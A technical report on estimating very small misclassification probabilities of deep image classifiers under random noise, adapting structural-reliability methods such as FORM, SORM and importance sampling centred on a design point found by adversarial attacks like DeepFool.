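# Importance sampling and line sampling for rare misclassifications in deep networks

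## The probability that random noise makes a classifier err

An image classifier is a function, usually a deep neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list. Cameras, compression and transmission all add noise to images, so a network that labels a clean image correctly may mislabel a noisy copy. When the noise is mild, a well-trained network may mislabel only one copy in a million, or one in a trillion. Even rates that low matter when the network helps to steer a vehicle. They are hard to measure by repeatedly adding random noise and counting the errors, because the first error may take a very long time to appear.

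Structural engineers also need to estimate very small failure probabilities, such as those of bridges and slopes, and in the field of structural reliability they have developed methods that do this with few simulations. Two of these methods, importance sampling and line sampling, start from the nearest point at which the system fails. For a neural network, an adversarial attack can find such a point by searching for a small perturbation that changes the label.

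### The score function

For each image the network computes one number per class, the logit of that class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Let c be the class that the network predicts for the clean image, and let f_j be the logit of class j for a noisy copy. The score function is

s = max over j ≠ c of f_j − f_c,

the largest wrong-class logit minus the logit of the original class. Suppose the clean image gets 9.0 for "cat", 6.5 for "dog" and 1.2 for "truck". Then s = −2.5. If noise shifts the first two logits to 7.1 and 7.4, s rises to 0.3 and the label flips. The classifier errs exactly when s is zero or more. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, define the score this way, and so did Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*.

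Here, a classifier errs when it labels a noisy copy of an image differently from the clean image. If the network labels a clean picture of a cat "dog", for example, any other label for a noisy copy counts as an error, even "cat".

The failure probability p is the probability that the score s is at least 0 when the noise follows a stated distribution. Right and wrong labels alone would be enough to define p, but s also measures how close a correctly labelled copy is to an error, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change the pixels to bring the error closer. Computing s from class probabilities instead of logits would leave its sign, and therefore p, unchanged. But when the network is nearly certain, the probabilities hardly change and the gradient almost vanishes, so logits are safer for any method that follows gradients.

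### One image or a whole test set, noise or an attacker

The failure probability p is defined for one clean image, one noise distribution and one network. Researchers call it the local probability of failure. The error rate over a noisy test set is the average of p over all the test images, and is much easier to measure. Tit and colleagues point out that plain counting works for the average because a few fragile images dominate it. In a test set of 10,000 images, for example, fifty might lie so near a class boundary that noise flips their label one time in five, while each of the others has p = 10⁻⁹. The average is then 0.001, but practically all of it comes from the fifty, so the 10⁻⁹ cannot be recovered from it.

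Random noise must be longer than a malicious perturbation to cause errors, and the ratio between the two lengths grows with the number of pixel values d. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance D from the clean image. An attacker can move the image straight toward the boundary, which takes a perturbation of length D. Random noise of length L moves the image only about L/√d toward the boundary, so its length must be roughly D√d before errors become common. √d is 28 for a 28 × 28 grey image and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Tit and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which Franceschi and others found the same 1/√d ratio for neural networks. A network can therefore be easy to attack even when random noise is very unlikely to make it err.

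An attack alone does not give p, because it finds at most one failing image. That image may be isolated or part of a large failure region, and a failing image may still exist if the attack finds none.

Formal verification gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes it as a proof that no input within distance ε of the clean one changes the predicted class. It uses no noise distribution, so a single counterexample refutes the property, however improbable it is. Deciding the property correctly in every case is NP-hard in the number of neurons.

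### Standard normal space

Engineers first express different kinds of noise in a common form so that the same reliability methods work for all of them. They draw a vector X of independent standard Gaussian variables (mean 0, variance 1) and turn it into pixel noise with a fixed map. X takes values in standard normal space, and s(x) now means the score of the image that the map produces from the point x. In the two pixel-by-pixel maps below, the origin corresponds to the clean image.

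Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, list three maps.

- Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ: multiply each coordinate by σ. The map is a plain rescaling, and flat boundaries stay flat.
- Uniform noise on [−ε, ε] in each pixel: replace each coordinate x by ε(2Φ(x) − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most x. Φ(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rest stretches that interval to [−ε, ε].
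- Uniform noise inside a ball of radius ε: draw two more coordinates than there are pixel values, divide the vector by its length, drop the two extra coordinates and multiply by ε.

(The 2021 paper's uniform map has Φ⁻¹ where it needs Φ, because a Gaussian coordinate can take any value and Φ⁻¹ accepts only numbers between 0 and 1.) Noise whose pixels depend on one another needs more elaborate maps, such as the inverse Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations.

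The density of X at a point x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. The failing point nearest the origin therefore has the highest density of all failing points, and is called the design point. Uniform pixel noise has no such point in its original coordinates, because every noise pattern in the box has the same density.

The uniform map shrinks gradients as the noise approaches its maximum, ε. A coordinate of 1 already gives 68% of ε, a coordinate of 2 gives 95%, and a coordinate of 3 gives 99.7%; the faces of the box lie at infinity. By the chain rule, the gradient of s with respect to a coordinate x is the gradient with respect to the pixel multiplied by 2εφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. This factor is 90 times smaller at x = 3 than at x = 0, so a search that follows gradients has little effect on pixels that it has already pushed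 near their limit. The map also makes a boundary that is flat in pixel space curved in standard normal space.

### Clipping to the valid pixel range

Pixel values have limits, commonly 0 for black and 1 for white, and added noise can overshoot them. Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package that estimates failure probabilities of neural networks by crude Monte Carlo and by importance sampling, takes a lower and an upper bound for the pixels among its inputs. The usual remedy is to clip, that is, to set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With Gaussian noise the map for a pixel of clean value v becomes

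min(1, max(0, v + σx)).

Clipping adds a step to the computation of s but does not change the distribution of X, so p is still the probability that s(X) ≥ 0. However, clipping means that the map from X to the image is no longer one-to-one. With v = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, every coordinate above 1 gives the same white pixel, and 16% of all draws fall there. If the pixel starts out black, half of all draws leave it black.

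Clipping complicates searches in standard normal space because s is constant in each coordinate beyond its clipping threshold, so that component of the gradient is zero. At the threshold s has a kink, and for a black pixel the kink lies at the origin, where a search would naturally start. Clipping bends the decision boundary even for a linear classifier. It also simplifies the search, because no coordinate of the design point can lie beyond its threshold. Moving such a coordinate back to the threshold would leave the image unchanged and bring the point closer to the origin.

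For uniform noise, an experimenter can avoid the flat parts of the map by restricting the interval to valid pixel values before drawing. If a and b are the lowest and highest values the pixel may take, the map a + (b − a)Φ(x) is one-to-one, but it changes the noise distribution. With ε = 0.1, a black pixel has an average value of 0.05 under the restricted interval and 0.025 under clipping, where half the draws are exactly 0. Two experiments with "uniform noise, ε = 0.1, valid pixels" may therefore measure different probabilities, and comparing them requires knowing the exact map used in each.

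### Counting errors: crude Monte Carlo

Crude Monte Carlo draws N noise vectors from their true distribution, runs the network on each noisy image and takes the fraction of errors as the estimate of p. Its accuracy follows from a short calculation. Let I be 1 if a draw causes an error and 0 if it does not. The mean of I is p. Since I² = I, the mean of I² is also p, so the variance of I is p − p² = p(1 − p). The average of N independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/N. Its standard deviation divided by p is the coefficient of variation,

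√((1 − p)/(Np)).

A coefficient of variation of 0.1 means a typical error of 10% of the true value, which is good precision for rare events. Setting the formula equal to 0.1 gives N = 100(1 − p)/p, or about 10⁸ draws for p = 10⁻⁶. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The experimenter therefore has to collect about a hundred misclassifications.

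At 10,000 images a second, 10⁸ draws take a little under three hours, which is tolerable for one image but not for a test set. At p = 10⁻¹², the same precision takes 10¹⁴ draws, or about 317 years. The error shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

Stopping early can leave the estimate far from the true value. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and the budget is 100,000 draws. In about 90% of such experiments, no errors occur and the estimate is zero. Nearly all the rest have one error and give an estimate of 10⁻⁵, ten times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the right value, but none is close to it and most are too low. Tit and colleagues (2023) describe this tendency to underestimate as familiar in Monte Carlo methods for rare events, and attribute it to a few very large values that raise the average.

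Showing only that p lies below some limit takes fewer draws than estimating p. If N draws produce no error, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so three million draws without an error support the claim that p < 10⁻⁶. The number of draws needed still grows in proportion to 1/p.

The formula for crude Monte Carlo includes neither the number of pixels nor the shape of the failure region, and the method is unbiased for any classifier. These advantages are hard to match with other methods. A better estimator has to reduce the relative second moment, which is the mean square of one draw's contribution divided by p². For crude Monte Carlo this is p/p² = 1/p, or a million at p = 10⁻⁶. The relative second moment minus one is the squared coefficient of variation of a single draw, and dividing that by N gives the squared coefficient of variation of the whole estimate.

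### The half-space example

To check an estimator one needs a case with a known answer. The simplest is a linear score,

s(x) = u·x − β,

where u is a vector of length 1 and β a positive number. The classifier errs on everything beyond a flat boundary at distance β from the origin, so the failure region is a half-space. Since u has length 1, u·X is itself a standard Gaussian variable, whatever the dimension, and

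p = P(u·X ≥ β) = Φ(−β).

The design point is βu, where the reliability index β is its distance from the origin. A boundary at β = 4.75 gives one error in a million.

| Failure probability p | Reliability index β | Crude Monte Carlo draws for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 10¹⁴ |

The distance to the boundary grows slowly as the probability p falls rapidly, so a method that works with distances may be able to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting misclassifications. For the same reason, a small error in the distance causes a large relative error in p. Moving the boundary from 4.75 to 4.85, about 2%, lowers p by 39%.

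Engineers define β in two ways, which agree for a half-space. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) starts from the probability and sets β = −Φ⁻¹(p). *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) uses the older geometric definition, the distance to the design point, which this report follows from here on. With this definition, Φ(−β) only approximates p when the boundary is curved. In two soil-engineering problems in that paper, the approximation gave 3.07 × 10⁻³ and 1.83 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.87 × 10⁻³ and 1.73 × 10⁻⁴ from crude Monte Carlo with ten million samples. Errors of 6 or 7% are harmless, but those are mild cases, and the paper warns about strong curvature and multiple design points.

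With d = 784, a typical noise vector has length close to √784 = 28, although the boundary of the half-space is only 4.75 from the origin. The draws that cause errors are hardly longer, about 28.4 on average, but have an unusually large component along u. The design point, with a length of 4.75, has the highest density of any failing point, yet random draws practically never land near it.

Some estimators fail even on half-spaces. *Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis* (2025) used half-spaces with boundaries between 2.5 and 7.5 as a benchmark. In 100 dimensions, the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling that uses earlier draws to learn where to sample next, could not find the correct probability for boundaries at 4.5 or beyond, even with 500,000 samples in each round. Webb and colleagues had already rejected this method for neural networks, arguing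 that importance sampling works poorly in many dimensions. They chose a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of noise vectors towards failure in stages.

### Counting model calls

Running times depend on the hardware, so comparisons between estimators usually count model calls, where one call is one forward pass of the network on one input. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, so Tit and colleagues (2023) count each gradient as two calls, and the figures in later sections do the same. An attack that takes 50 gradient steps uses 100 calls, while crude Monte Carlo uses 10⁸ at p = 10⁻⁶.

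The count doesn't reflect that crude Monte Carlo can process its draws in large batches, or all at once if the hardware allows, whereas each step of an attack must wait for the previous one. A hundred sequential calls therefore take longer than a hundred calls in one batch, but not nearly long enough to offset a million-to-one difference.

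## Finding the design point with an adversarial attack

Finding the design point x* means solving the problem

minimise ‖x‖ subject to s(x) ≥ 0,

where the smallest ‖x‖ is β. Machine-learning researchers solve a very similar problem when they look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define a classifier's robustness at an image as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Length here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

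For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ the two problems are the same. A point x in standard normal space stands for the pixel perturbation δ = σx, whose length is σ‖x‖. The shortest failing perturbation δ* therefore corresponds to the shortest failing x, and

β = ‖δ*‖/σ.

One attack gives β for every level of Gaussian noise, as long as the noise map does not clip pixels. If the shortest perturbation has length 1.2, for example, then β is 6 at σ = 0.2 and 4.8 at σ = 0.25. With clipping, the design point is the shortest perturbation that keeps every pixel in its valid range, so the attack needs that restriction too. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that the exact minimum distance without the restriction is a lower bound on the distance with it.

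Brau and colleagues also prove that the solution x* lies on the boundary. If s were positive at x*, it would still be positive at a point slightly closer to the origin, because the network's output is continuous. That point would be a shorter failing point than x*, which contradicts the definition of x*.

Many attacks are not designed to find the failing image nearest in L2 distance. Some maximise the network's loss within a fixed perturbation size, which yields a failing image but usually not the nearest one. Repeating such an attack with progressively smaller limits finds a closer image. Others minimise the largest change to any single pixel, which can produce a perturbation much longer in L2 than the shortest one.

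### A reliability search step by step

Engineers often find the design point with the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler algorithm, HLRF for short. It starts at the origin, and each step works as follows.

1. Compute the score s(xₖ) and its gradient g at the current point xₖ.
2. Replace s by its linear approximation, s(xₖ) + g·(x − xₖ). This approximation is zero on a flat boundary.
3. Move to the point of that flat boundary that is closest to the origin:

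xₖ₊₁ = [(g·xₖ − s(xₖ))/‖g‖²] g.

The search ends when x stops moving. Then s(x) = 0 and x is a multiple of g, so the line from the origin to x meets the boundary at a right angle. On any smooth boundary, the point nearest the origin has this property.

### DeepFool

The DeepFool attack uses the same linear approximation. For a classifier with two classes, its update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − [s(xₖ)/‖g‖²] g.

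DeepFool moves to the point of the flat boundary closest to the current point xₖ, whereas HLRF moves to the point closest to the origin. Starting from the origin, both methods take the same first step. In later steps, the HLRF update equals the DeepFool update minus the part of xₖ that is perpendicular to g. That part lengthens the perturbation but, at least to first order, does not raise the score. DeepFool also stops as soon as the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their two-class algorithm as a form of Newton's method for solving equations, and say that the attack is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation.

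An example in two dimensions shows the difference. Let

s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁²/4 − 4.

At the origin, s = −4 and g = (1, 1), so both methods move to (2, 2). There s = 1 and the label has changed, so DeepFool stops, while HLRF continues. The gradient at (2, 2) is (2, 1) and g·x is 6, so the update gives (6 − 1)/5 × (2, 1) = (2, 1). At this point s is 0 and the gradient is again (2, 1), so HLRF has reached the design point.

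| End of the search | Point | Distance from the origin | Φ(−distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.0023 |
| DeepFool, moved back to the boundary | (1.66, 1.66) | 2.34 | 0.0096 |
| HLRF | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.0127 |

Numerical integration gives a true failure probability of 0.0135. Using DeepFool's end point as the design point gives an estimate only slightly more than a sixth of that. Moving the point back to the boundary removes most of the error, and the rest comes from the direction, which is 18 degrees off.

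With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary of every other class and steps towards the nearest. The estimate is the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. In the earlier cat example, "dog" trailed "cat" by 2.5 and "truck" trailed by 7.8. If the gradient has length 0.5 for "dog" and 2 for "truck", the estimated distances are 5 and 3.9, so DeepFool steps towards the "truck" boundary even though "truck" has the lower logit. HLRF applied to s follows only the wrong class with the largest logit, here "dog", and can converge to the farther boundary.

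DeepFool finishes by multiplying its perturbation by 1.02 to make sure that it crosses the boundary. This does not harm an attack, but in a reliability calculation with β = 7.03, the extra 2% lowers Φ(−β) by almost two thirds.

### Other attacks, and their use in reliability

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.20 times the length of the image. An attack by Szegedy and others, which solves a series of optimisation problems, averaged 0.25, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the signs of the gradient, averaged 1.0. The difference between 0.20 and 0.25 matters because Φ(−β) falls rapidly as β increases. If the true β is 4.75, a perturbation 25% too long gives 5.94 and reduces Φ(−β) from one in a million to about 1.4 in a billion.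 The fast gradient sign method is of little use here, because its perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount and is much longer than necessary.

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slower. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a loss, and the most effective loss was max(0, −s) in the notation used here. The loss is zero once the classifier errs, so only the length matters after that. The right weight differs from image to image, so the attack repeats the optimisation for several weights. A newer attack, DDN (decoupling direction and norm), avoids this repetition by searching on a sphere around the clean image and adjusting the radius after each attempt.

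In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to guide the sampling, and acknowledge that their method depends on how effective the attacks are. The package from Thales requires a design-point search before importance sampling. It provides a Newton search and a search that uses attacks from Foolbox, a library of adversarial attacks.

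### Uniform noise

When the noise is uniform in each pixel, dividing an L2 distance by the noise level no longer gives β, because the failing point closest in pixel space may not be the most probable one in standard normal space.

The boundary closest in pixel space is not always the one that noise crosses most often. For example, suppose two pixels each have independent, uniform noise between −1 and 1, and there are two possible boundaries. The first requires a change of at least 0.95 in pixel one. The second requires the two changes to add up to at least 1.4, and its closest point is (0.7, 0.7), at a distance of 0.99, so the first boundary is closer in pixel space. In standard normal space, the second is closer, because a change of 0.95 becomes a coordinate of 1.96, while (0.7, 0.7) becomes (1.04, 1.04), at a distance of 1.47. Noise crosses the second boundary with probability 4.5% and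 the first with probability 2.5%, because moderate changes to two pixels are more likely than a change that pushes one pixel almost to its limit.

The search must therefore run in standard normal space. In practice, one places the noise map in front of the network and attacks the combined function, with the origin as the clean input. Running the attack in pixel space and converting the result afterwards can greatly underestimate the error probability. An attack that changes each of 784 pixels by 90% of the maximum gives coordinates of ±1.645, at a distance of 46 from the origin. The estimated error probability is then Φ(−46), which is below 10⁻⁴⁶⁰, even if errors are quite common. Such a point can still serve as a starting point for the search.

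HLRF and DeepFool both divide by the squared length of the gradient. Where the uniform map shrinks the gradient, a single step can therefore move many coordinates far into the flat part of the map. Limiting the step length prevents this.

### The first-order estimate

The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary with its tangent plane at the design point. Because x* is perpendicular to the boundary, this plane lies at distance β from the origin. The failure region becomes a half-space, whose probability is Φ(−β), so

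p ≈ Φ(−β).

FORM needs no sampling after the search. If the failure region is convex, it lies entirely beyond the tangent plane, so FORM overestimates the failure probability. If the region of correct labels is convex, as in the two-dimensional example, FORM underestimates it (0.0127 instead of 0.0135).

For other boundary shapes, β = 4.75 is compatible with almost any failure probability p unless more is known about the shape. Every failing point is at least β from the origin, so p cannot exceed the probability that the noise vector is longer than β. In 784 dimensions the vector's typical length is 28, so this upper limit is practically 1.

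### The curvature correction

The second-order reliability method (SORM) takes curvature into account. Rotate the axes so that one of them points at the design point, and let the boundary's height along that axis be

β + ½ Σ κᵢyᵢ²,

where y₁, …, y_{d−1} are the sideways coordinates and κᵢ are the boundary's principal curvatures. A positive κᵢ means that the boundary bends away from the origin. For a given sideways position, the probability of exceeding this height is Φ(−β − a), with a = ½ Σ κᵢyᵢ². When β is large and a is small, Φ(−β − a) is close to Φ(−β)e^(−βa). Each yᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the mean of exp(−βκᵢyᵢ²/2) is (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2). Multiplying over all sideways directions gives Breitung's formula:

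p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ᵢ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

In the two-dimensional example, the only curvature κ is −0.0447, so βκ is −0.1. The factor of 1.054 raises the estimate from 0.0127 to 0.0134, which is about 1% below the true value.

In high dimensions, many small curvatures can matter more than one large one. One example is a linear classifier that gives equal weight to 784 pixels, with its boundary placed so that p is 10⁻⁶ under uniform noise. FORM is exact for this classifier under Gaussian noise, but the uniform map bends the boundary slightly. The design point lies at β = 3.45 and each curvature is only 0.0044, yet FORM gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is 280 times too high. Each Breitung factor is about 0.99, but the product of all 783 is 0.0028, which lowers the estimate to 7.8 × 10⁻⁷.

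The SORM formula is accurate only for large β, and it breaks down as βκᵢ approaches −1, where the boundary curves around the origin like a sphere. SORM also has to extrapolate the curvature measured at the design point x*. Failing noise vectors in 784 dimensions have length about 28, so most of them are roughly 28 from x*, and the curvature has to hold over that whole distance.

In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the logits are piecewise linear in the pixels. Under Gaussian noise, the second derivatives of s are therefore zero almost everywhere. The curvatures computed from them are also zero, so SORM gives the same value as FORM even if the boundary bends at thousands of kinks. Comparing gradients at points some distance apart would detect the bending, but it takes about one gradient per coordinate. At two model calls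 per gradient, that is 1,568 calls for a 28 × 28 grey image and about 300,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Both formulas also leave out any other failure region, which may add as much probability as the one the search found. Tit (2024) stresses in his thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, that traditional reliability methods are difficult to apply to the complex, high-dimensional data of deep learning. For a neural network, it is safer to use FORM as a first guess and estimate the failure probability by sampling.

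### How flat the boundaries are, and the √d gap

The evidence that real networks have nearly flat boundaries comes largely from work on the gap between adversarial and random perturbations. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, compare the adversarial distance D with L, the typical length that random noise must have before the error probability reaches a chosen level q. For a linear classifier with two classes, and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel, they prove that for q below 1/3

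√(d/(2 ln(1/q))) ≤ L/D ≤ √(d/(1 − √(3q))).

Both limits are proportional to √d. If the noise is stronger in some directions, the factor √d becomes ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖, where w is the classifier's weight vector and Σ is the noise covariance, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. The gap is smaller when the noise is strong in the directions the classifier relies on.

Gaussian noise has L = σ√d, and D = βσ, so L/D = √d/β. At q = 10⁻⁶, the theorem's limits allow any β from 1.0 to 5.26, while the exact value for a half-space is 4.75. Half-spaces with β in that range have failure probabilities from 0.16 down to 7 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem gives the scale of noise at which errors appear, but its limits are too wide to replace an estimate of p.

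Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is "locally approximately flat". The boundary must stay between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D from the image, out to a radius of about √d times the adversarial distance, because the random noise lies that far out. The limits on L/D then widen by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, with slightly different constants. A γ of 0.1 hardly affects the √d rule but has a large effect on the probability of a rare event. With β = 4.75, the two planes correspond to failure probabilities of 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, a ratio of 110.

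They tested the theory on VGG-19, a deep network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and used DeepFool to measure the adversarial distance. For uniform noise, they fitted one constant on a linear digit classifier and used it to predict the noise level at which 1.5% of noisy copies of a photograph change label. The predictions for 200 photographs were accurate for all the types of uniform noise they tried. With Gaussian noise confined to nearly white pixels and an error level of 15%, the ratio L/D mostly stayed between ½√d and 2√d over 30,000 photographs, although it rose above the upper limit for images with many white pixels. These experiments support the √d rule well, but at error rates thousands of times higher than those considered here.

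The paper also shows cross-sections of a network's boundary along random directions, and they look almost straight. The boundary in the uniform-noise example above would look almost straight too, because it rises by only 1.7 over a sideways distance of 28, but that rise makes FORM wrong by a factor of 280.

### How the search fails

Every failing point that a search returns is at least as far away as the design point. Search errors can therefore only make β too large and Φ(−β) too small, so the network looks safer than it is. A misplaced point also increases the variance of the sampling estimators.

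The simplest error is that the attack returns a point beyond the boundary. Bisection along the line from that point to the origin corrects this. Each model call halves the error, so ten calls reduce it about a thousandfold. The method assumes that the line crosses the boundary only once.

A point on the boundary may lie in the wrong direction. At the design point of a smooth boundary, x and the gradient of s are parallel, which can be checked by computing one gradient. If the angle between them is large, a few HLRF steps from the attack's end point usually reduce it, though they do not always converge. Close to the design point, each step multiplies the sideways error in the direction with curvature κᵢ by −βκᵢ, the same quantity that appears in the Breitung factor. If βκᵢ exceeds 1, the search jumps from side to side with growing error and needs shorter steps. The angle is a less reliable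 guide for ReLU networks and clipped pixels, because the design point may be at a kink, where the gradient changes abruptly.

Local minima are harder to detect. The boundary can have several points that are closer to the origin than all their neighbours, and x is parallel to the gradient at each of them. Starting from different random points and keeping the shortest result helps, but does not guarantee finding the closest point. Brau and colleagues know of no earlier attack with a bound on its error for a given image. They derive such a bound for their own method, which searches for the boundary along a straight line in the gradient's direction. The bound applies only to images within a certain distance of the boundary, where the gradient is almost parallel to the shortest path to it. Since that distance does not depend on the noise, such an image can still have a tiny failure probability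 if the noise is weak enough.

It is less clear how far ordinary attacks fall short in practice. Brau and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepFool's perturbations were nearly as short as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Such agreement is weak evidence that the attacks have found the minimum, because both follow gradients and may miss the same nearby point. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes an attack that exploits the piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks. Within one linear piece, finding the shortest perturbation is a convex problem with no false minima, so the attack solves it there and then samples another piece to examine. In most cases it did at least as well as the best of DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent, a widely used attack that takes repeated gradient steps within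 a fixed limit.

Masked gradients can make a search fail. Defensive distillation, a training method intended to protect networks, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dispute that it made the networks much more robust. Anyone using the earlier attacks to find design points would have found almost none, and might have concluded that p was negligible. In the lecture slides *Security of AI/ML* (2024), Furon also describes a defender inserting a non-differentiable step between two layers to block the gradient. He cites work by Athalye and others that circumvented seven published defences.

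Increasing the noise until errors are common enough to count is a quick check against all these failures. If the search gives β = 4.75 for Gaussian noise, doubling σ halves β, and FORM then predicts an error rate of 0.9%, or about 88 errors in 10,000 draws. Several hundred errors would suggest that the search has missed a closer failure point or that the boundary is far from flat. A count near 88 is reassuring but not conclusive, since a region that matters at the original noise level may contribute little at the higher one.

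### What the search costs

DeepFool typically needs about three steps and computes one gradient per class in each step. Brau and colleagues count this as 2CK passes through the network for C classes and K steps. Three steps therefore take 60 passes for ten classes and 6,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, unless the search considers only the few classes with the largest logits. HLRF on the score s needs one gradient per step regardless of the number of classes, so ten steps take 20 passes.

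A Carlini–Wagner search with nine weights and 1,000 gradient steps for each would take 18,000 calls, less than 0.02% of the 10⁸ calls that crude Monte Carlo needs at p = 10⁻⁶. Φ(−β) is so sensitive to β that a slower attack or several restarts can be well worth the extra calls.

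## Importance sampling centred on the design point

Importance sampling starts from the design point, as FORM does, but assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary. It shifts the noise distribution to centre it on the design point, runs the network on each draw, and corrects the error count for the shift.

### Weighted counting

Let φ(x) be the true density of the noise in standard normal space. Let q(x) be the density of the proposal, the distribution that the experimenter draws from instead. A draw that makes the classifier err counts not as 1 but as its weight,

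w(x) = φ(x)/q(x).

If the proposal produces a certain noise pattern a thousand times as often as real noise does, for example, that pattern has a weight of 0.001. With N draws X₁, …, X_N from the proposal, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{s(Xᵢ) ≥ 0} w(Xᵢ),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The mean of one term is

∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} [φ(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} φ(x) dx = p,

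so the estimator is unbiased. The cancellation requires q to be positive wherever the classifier errs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the condition in this form. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, state a stricter one, that q must be positive wherever φ is. If q is zero on part of the failure region, the estimate leaves that part out, however many draws one takes.

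A Gaussian proposal is positive everywhere, so the estimator is unbiased for any centre. But a bad centre can make the variance so large that no practical number of draws gives a useful estimate.

The best proposal is the true density restricted to the failure region and divided by p. Every draw from it is an error with weight p, so a single draw would give p exactly. We can't use this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown p, but a good proposal should resemble it.

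### Moving the noise to the design point

The simplest practical proposal is N(c, I), a Gaussian with centre c and the same width as the true noise. The constants in the two densities cancel, which leaves

w(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2 + ‖x − c‖²/2) = exp(−c·x + ‖c‖²/2).

A draw has the form X = c + Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian vector. If c is the design point, then ‖c‖ = β and the weight becomes exp(−c·Z − β²/2). The weight depends on Z only through Z₁, the component of Z along the line from the origin to the design point.

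For a half-space with β = 4.75, a draw with Z₁ = 0.1 lies just beyond the boundary and has weight 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. A draw with Z₁ = 1 is also an error, but its weight is only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A draw with Z₁ = −0.3 is not an error, so it contributes nothing. Over many draws, the average contribution is about 10⁻⁶.

In 784 dimensions, draws from this proposal typically lie far from the design point, at a distance of about 28, which is also how far ordinary noise lies from the origin. The shift adds 4.75 to one component and leaves the other 783 unchanged. The resulting vectors have a typical length of 28.4, the same as the noise that causes errors.

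### From attack to confidence interval

Tit and Furon compare their attack-guided importance sampling with FORM, SORM and the cross-entropy method. A simple version with a single centre works as follows.

1. Run an attack in standard normal space and refine its end point by bisection and a few HLRF steps. The result is c, and its length is β.
2. Draw N standard Gaussian vectors Zᵢ and set Xᵢ = c + Zᵢ.
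3. Run the network on the N corresponding images and compute the scores s(Xᵢ).
4. Set Yᵢ = exp(−c·Zᵢ − β²/2) if s(Xᵢ) ≥ 0, and Yᵢ = 0 otherwise.
5. Take the average of the Yᵢ as the estimate p̂. With V as their sample variance, the 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(V/N).

The draws are independent, so step 3 can run in one batch. If the noise map clips pixels, the weight still has to come from the unclipped vector Zᵢ, because noise recomputed from the finished image would be wrong at every pixel clipped to black or white.

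Fixing N in advance is safer than stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, because the contributions are very uneven. A run that has not yet had many large ones has both a low estimate and a low sample variance. In the half-space with β = 4.75, the 8% of draws that land past the boundary by less than 0.21 supply 65% of the estimate.

Users can check the interval by repeating the whole experiment and seeing how much the estimates vary from run to run. The package from Thales has a setting for the number of repetitions. It can also save the weights, which lets users check for weight degeneracy, where a few draws supply nearly all of the total.

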